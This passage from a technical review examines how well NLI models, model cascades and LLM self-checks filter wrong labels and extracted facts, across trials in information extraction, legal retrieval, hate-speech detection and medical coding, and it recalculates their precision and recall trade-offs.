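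None of these trials used a first-stage model close to the strongest available in late 2026. The newest trial tested a small model from an older generation, and the version of ChatGPT tested dates from 2023. The results suggest that a filter will bring small gains where a current model already gets nearly all the labels right. If a strong model still gets one label in five wrong, a filter has more errors to catch, but it can catch them only if they show in the model's stated reasons.

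## Trials that check labels and extracted claims against the source text

A check against the source text can catch errors that don't show in the stated reason. Most trials of such checks are on information extraction, in which a model picks short facts out of a text, and far fewer are on classification.

### Word matching and NLI in PERSEUS

*PERSEUS* (Dalal and McGinty, 2026) describes a system that turns text, images and recordings into a database of facts. The system first converts everything to text. Llama 3 8B then writes each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "flavonoids, are found in, fruits". A filter tests every triple in four steps.

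1. A search picks the three sentences closest to the triple in wording and meaning.
2. If a sentence contains both the subject and the object, the triple gets a confidence of 0.95 and passes.
3. Otherwise, the program writes the triple as a sentence, and a BART model trained on MultiNLI computes an entailment score. A score above 0.7 passes.
4. If the score is too low, the program adds an earlier sentence to the premise and tries again.

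The word match in step 2 doesn't check the relation. "The company never issued the refund" contains both "company" and "refund", so the match would confirm the triple "company, issued, refund". Dalal and McGinty acknowledge that this step can accept unrelated words.

The test used CaRB, a collection of sentences with an answer key of facts. Precision rose from 64.5% to 75.5%, a gain of 11 percentage points that the abstract reports as 11%. Wrong triples fell by 54.6%, from 1,229 to 558, but correct ones also fell, from 2,232 to 1,722. Recall dropped from 74.2% to 57.2% and F1 from 0.69 to 0.65. The system removed 671 wrong triples and lost 510 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong triple does at least 0.76 times as much harm as a missing one.

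The paper's significance test compares which of the 3,009 facts in the answer key each version found, so it confirms the loss of recall, not the gain in precision that the paper cites it for. An 11-point gain in precision over thousands of triples is still too large to be due to chance. In the same comparison, the filtered version found 151 facts that the unfiltered one missed. A filter can't add facts, so something else must have differed, perhaps the triples that Llama extracted in each run or the way the scoring matched them to the key.

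It's unclear how much of the gain came from NLI, because Dalal and McGinty didn't test the system without it. The best available evidence is their *Echo-LLM* (2025), which describes a text-only system with the same results on CaRB and attributes 65% of rejections to word matching, 30% to NLI and 5% to the search. That would give NLI about 350 of the 1,181 net rejections, but the breakdown doesn't show how many were correct. *Echo-LLM* also requires both a word match and entailment to accept a triple, whereas in *PERSEUS* a word match is enough, so a failed match could not reject a triple by itself.

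### The cascade in KGHaluBench

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a cascade to grade the knowledge of 25 LLMs. The benchmark asks a model for a 200-word overview of a person, place or work, including three details such as occupation and place of birth. A program takes the correct details from the public database Wikidata and writes each one as a sentence. The model's overview is the premise and each of these sentences is a hypothesis, so the cascade tests whether an unverified text contains a known fact. A label filter instead tests an unverified label against a trusted text.

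1. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI compares the overview with the fact. If it returns entailment, the fact counts as correct and the check ends.
2. If it returns neutral or contradiction, Llama 3.1 8B judges whether the overview explicitly states the fact. If Llama says no, the fact counts as incorrect and the check ends.
3. If Llama says yes and RoBERTa said neutral, the fact counts as correct.
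4. If Llama says yes and RoBERTa said contradiction, a third model, Mistral 7B, sees both opinions and chooses between them.

| Deciding model | Facts settled | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 27.58% | 0.36 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.39% | 1.91 seconds |
| Mistral 7B | 1.03% | 2.35 seconds |

The cascade saves little time. The published average of 1.49 seconds per fact fits the table only if each time in the table includes the earlier stages. Llama alone would then need about 1.91 − 0.36 = 1.55 seconds, so running RoBERTa first saves about 4%. The saving is small because Llama 3.1 8B is fairly fast. With a large, expensive LLM, avoiding 28% of the calls would cut the cost by nearly 28%.

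The cascade agreed with people on 87.74% of 405 judgements, compared with 79.18% for GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it was told to accept facts that the overview "clearly implied", whereas the people looked for explicit statements. Robertson and colleagues didn't report the agreement of RoBERTa or Llama alone, so the trial doesn't show that combining them improved accuracy. Mistral can't have made much difference, because it decided only about one fact in a hundred.

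A label filter could use the models in the same order but would need a different prompt for Llama. Otherwise, Llama would probably reject the correct label for the refund record, because the record never explicitly states that the assistant made a false statement.

### LLMs that review their own extractions

Assi, Karabadji and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, had each LLM list relations between the genes, diseases and drugs in 75 abstracts from the BioRED collection. The model then judged whether the text explicitly supported each relation it had listed, looking for negation, speculation and reversed direction. For example, one model rejected "metformin treats patients" because the text said metformin was "not recommended" for certain patients.

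The abstract reports 58.5% fewer false positives and a precision of 74.1%, but these figures come from different models. The drop in false positives was for Llama 3.2 without a worked example, and that model's precision rose only from 5.0% to 7.9%. The 74.1% precision was for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

We can estimate Claude's recall after the review, which the paper doesn't give. If a model has a precision of $P$ and returns $F$ wrong relations, it returns $FP/(1-P)$ right ones. Claude had 95 wrong relations before the review, and so about 95 × 0.331/0.669 = 47 right ones. Afterwards it had 7 wrong and about 20 right. The review removed more than half of the right relations, so recall fell from 7.4% to about 3%. The last two columns of the next table show the results of this calculation for each model.

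| Model | Precision | Right relations kept | Wrong relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.1% → 74.1% | 43% | 7% |
| Claude 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.7% → 66.7% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking | 43.3% → 48.6% | 67% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% → 39.9% | 95% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2, with one worked example | 13.0% → 18.2% | 88% | 59% |

(Another table in the paper gives Llama's change as 18.2% to 30.7%. The figures here come from the table that also reports recall.)

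When Gemini reviewed its own relations, it accepted almost all of them, although more than 60% were wrong by the answer key. Assi and colleagues suggest that the review did little for Gemini because highly capable models may already produce nearly optimal results, but that explanation doesn't fit the error rate.

An LLM can also be too strict with its own inferences. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, had Mistral Large 2 extract triples from 15 descriptions of social situations and discard the inferences it found unsupported. It discarded 22.5% of all the triples, but people considered about four in five of the discarded triples acceptable. Measured against people's answers, this filtering raised precision from 93.0% to 96.4% but removed about 20% of the correct triples.

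An LLM verifier can also check output it didn't produce. *Knowledge Restoration-driven Prompt Optimization* (2026) used an LLM to judge entailment while improving the prompt for another extraction task. Replacing that LLM with a small DeBERTa model made the results only slightly worse. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) compared several filters for LLM-written triples, and all of them raised precision. The filter with the lowest recall used two LLM calls, first to turn the triple into a sentence and then to compare the meanings, and an error in either call could remove a correct triple.

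### High precision at COLIEE 2026

COLIEE is an annual contest in legal text processing. In one task, each system receives a fragment of a court decision and an earlier case, and must identify which paragraphs of the earlier case entail the fragment. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage entry. A keyword search selects paragraphs, a model ranks them, and an LLM accepts or rejects the highest-ranked ones.

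| Entry | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOWJ with Qwen3-235B | 76.0% | 24.8% | 0.374 |
| NOWJ with QwQ-32B | 70.3% | 28.2% | 0.403 |
| NOWJ with both models | 70.4% | 32.3% | 0.443 |
| IAI, the winning team | 45.0% | 53.7% | 0.490 |

NOWJ had the highest precision in the contest, but the team didn't submit a run without the LLM verifier, so comparing its results with other teams' can't show how much the verifier raised precision. Ngo and colleagues suspect that recall was low because the LLMs were too strict and the keyword search missed relevant paragraphs with different wording.

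The third run was described as accepting a paragraph only if both LLMs did, so it couldn't have found more correct paragraphs than either model alone. But the scores are consistent with totals of 73, 83 and 95 correct paragraphs out of 294 for the three runs. Either the runs gave the LLMs different paragraphs or the third run didn't use the rule described, so the result is not good evidence for requiring two verifiers to agree.

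### Direct trials on classification

Few published trials report the accuracy of text labels with and without an entailment filter. The closest match is *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher and Schneider, 2022), which used a BART NLI model rather than an LLM in its first stage. The model tested each text against the hypothesis "That contains hate speech."

They then used the same model to test further hypotheses based on the definition of hate speech. Since the definition requires an attack on a protected group, one filter tested hypotheses such as "This text is about women" and removed the hate speech label if none passed. Another separated quotations from the words around them, so that a post could quote hate speech to condemn it without being labelled. A third checked for people applying a slur to themselves. Unlike these filters, a fourth test could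 add the label to texts that compared people to animals.

With Goldzycher and Schneider's checks, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3% on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 constructed examples, and from 69.6% to 79.6% on ETHOS, a collection of 997 online comments. The ETHOS result is more reliable because they designed the checks by studying errors on HateCheck. The HateCheck results are still useful for seeing on which texts accuracy rose and on which it fell.

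| Kind of text | Accuracy with one hypothesis | Accuracy with all the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of an individual, not as a member of a protected group | 7.7% | 78.5% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group, such as a profession | 11.3% | 95.2% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate speech | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Condemnation that refers to hate speech without quoting it | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Implied hate | 89.3% | 76.4% |
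| Hate expressed with a slur | 85.4% | 72.9% |

The gain came from testing conditions that the label's name doesn't spell out. Running the original hypothesis again would have changed nothing, because the same model would have returned the same score. The losses occurred where the text met a condition in a way that wasn't obvious, such as by using a slur to attack a group without naming it in ordinary words.

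#### Revising medical codes

In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested a verifier on clinical coding, where doctors' notes are assigned codes from a list of about 72,000. The verifier replaces codes instead of rejecting them. A program looks up codes related to each predicted code in the official lists, and an LLM chooses the description that best fits the note. In one case, this changed "pain in right knee" to "pain in left knee".

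| First-stage model | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, trained on 67 notes | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| PLM-ICD, an older specialised model | 24.8 | 29.4 |

Verification added only 0.7 points for Haiku. The other 15.3 points of the gain of "up to 16" mentioned in the paper's introduction came from the extra training. Verification helped the weaker models and made almost no difference to the stronger ones. Another experiment gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the right code along with every kind of related code that the full system looks up. With the best prompt, the model chose the right code 82.2% of the time. Such a verifier would replace nearly one in five codes that were already right. A more accurate first-stage model produces more right codes that could be replaced, which may explain why verification helped the stronger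 models less.

Studies of labelling in social research offer some indirect evidence. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a review, reports that Ahtisham and colleagues raised Cohen's kappa by 58% by having LLMs check their own or each other's labels. The increase is relative, so kappa could have risen from 0.40 to 0.63, for example. The review also cites a study of more than 77,000 labelling decisions in which single LLMs did as well as or better than groups of LLMs that had to reach a consensus.

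### How far the extraction results carry over

The next table brings together the main trials. The recall figures marked "about" come from the calculation for self-review.

| Task and trial | Verifier | Precision | Recall | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from sentences (Dalal and McGinty) | Word match and BART NLI model | 64.5% → 75.5% | 74.2% → 57.2% | Llama 3 8B without the filter |
| Biomedical relations (Assi and colleagues) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, checking itself | 33.1% → 74.1% | 7.4% → about 3% | Claude without the review |
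| Biomedical relations (Assi and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro, checking itself | 38.3% → 39.9% | 25.7% → about 24% | Gemini without the review |
| Legal paragraphs (Ngo and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B | 76.0%, change unknown | 24.8%, change unknown | None without the verifier |
| Facts in model answers (Robertson and colleagues) | RoBERTa, Llama and Mistral cascade | Not reported; 87.7% agreement with people | Not reported | GPT-3.5, with 79.2% agreement |
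| Hate speech in comments (Goldzycher and Schneider) | BART NLI model with added hypotheses | Not reported; accuracy 69.6% → 79.6% | Not reported | Same model with one hypothesis |
| Medical codes (Yuan and colleagues) | LLM choosing among related codes | Not reported; F1 41.6 → 47.2 | Not reported | Claude 3 Haiku without the verifier |

Extracted facts usually repeat words from the text, which makes them easier to check than many labels. The refund record doesn't contain the words "false statement", so the word match in *PERSEUS* wouldn't help check that label, and the result would depend entirely on the NLI model.

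Extraction also leaves more errors to remove than most labelling tasks. On net, the *PERSEUS* filter kept 77% of the correct triples and 45% of the wrong ones. If it kept the same shares of 1,000 labels, 950 of them correct, it would remove about 217 correct labels and 27 wrong ones, and precision would rise only from 95% to 97%.

An NLI check may reject very little when the first-stage model is strong. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) filtered statements that OpenAI's o3 had written with citations. Three LLMs first tested whether each statement cited the most relevant document, and 90.35% passed. An NLI model then accepted 96.12% of the statements that remained.

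Answer keys for extraction may also be incomplete, so some correct facts are counted as errors. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction*, looked at extractions that were missing from the answer key but had high entailment scores. They checked a sample of 200 by hand and judged 80% correct. Their threshold was strict, since about 40% of the facts in the training data's answer key scored below it. Some of the "false positives" that a filter removes in an extraction trial may therefore be true. Label trials have a similar problem when the human labels are unreliable.

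### Labels that depend on tone, intent or outside rules

De Santis and colleagues also tested how an NLI model handles facts stated in a text and facts a reader has to infer. People sorted LLM-written triples into those the text stated, those they could deduce from it, and those that were wrong. The researchers then tested each triple with a DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, and the table shows the share of each group that the model accepted.

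| Texts and extracting model | Stated | Deducible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 17% | 0% |
| Social situations, GPT-4o mini | 95% | 58% | 86% |
| Short everyday events, Mistral Large 2 | 97% | 39% | 18% |
| Short everyday events, GPT-4o mini | 97% | 72% | 64% |

The study used only 30 texts and few of the triples were wrong, so the last column is imprecise. But the difference between stated and deducible facts appears in every row. The deducible facts included people's intentions, emotions and character, which many labels also describe.

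The wrong triples that passed often stated as fact something that a person had only said. The NLI model accepted "girl steals" because a sales associate had accused a girl of stealing. It also accepted that Robin loved an outfit because Robin had said so, although the text implied that she was only being polite. Customer-service logs have many sentences like these. "The customer accused the assistant of lying" doesn't establish that the assistant lied, but a small NLI model might well accept the label "false statement". Other errors resembled the conversion failures that Chen and colleagues found. The model also accepted the unfinished hypothesis "Bar is at", probably because its words matched the text.

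Tone can make a text's literal meaning suggest the wrong label. "Wonderful, only three more weeks until my refund" is a complaint, but its words express pleasure. LLMs often miss such cases before the verification step. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, LLMs missed an average of 75.0% of 35 sarcastic posts and 79.9% of 46 hateful ones. A verifier that only filters the LLM's labels can't recover these posts, and it may also reject some of the few that the LLM does find.

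In other cases, the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports that several posts by the same person show their stance more accurately than a single post. A verifier that reads only one post lacks the information the annotators got from the others. Agreement between the human annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.68 for stance but only 0.52 for hate speech, whose boundaries are less clear.

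A label can also be true of the text but wrong under outside rules. In medical coding, a note may state that a patient has difficulty walking and that a slipped disc is the cause. The rules then require the code for the disc and not the one for the symptom, but Yuan and colleagues found that LLMs often assign both. A text-to-label check would pass the symptom code because the note entails it. Similarly, for the biomedical relations, models wrote relations such as "results in", which the text supported but which did not match BioRED's fixed categories.

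The verifier needs the labelling rules as well as the text. *KREL* (2026), a design for medical coding, gives an LLM verifier the full note, the relevant passages, the descriptions of the codes and hints about how codes depend on one another. In content moderation, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that models flagged fewer harmless posts when given detailed rules with reasons instead of bare descriptions of the labels. Those models were assigning labels, not checking them, but a verifier given only a bare label lacks the same information. A small NLI model may perform poorly with a long list of rules in its premise, so the program can apply the simple rules itself, for example by removing a symptom code whenever the code for its cause is present.
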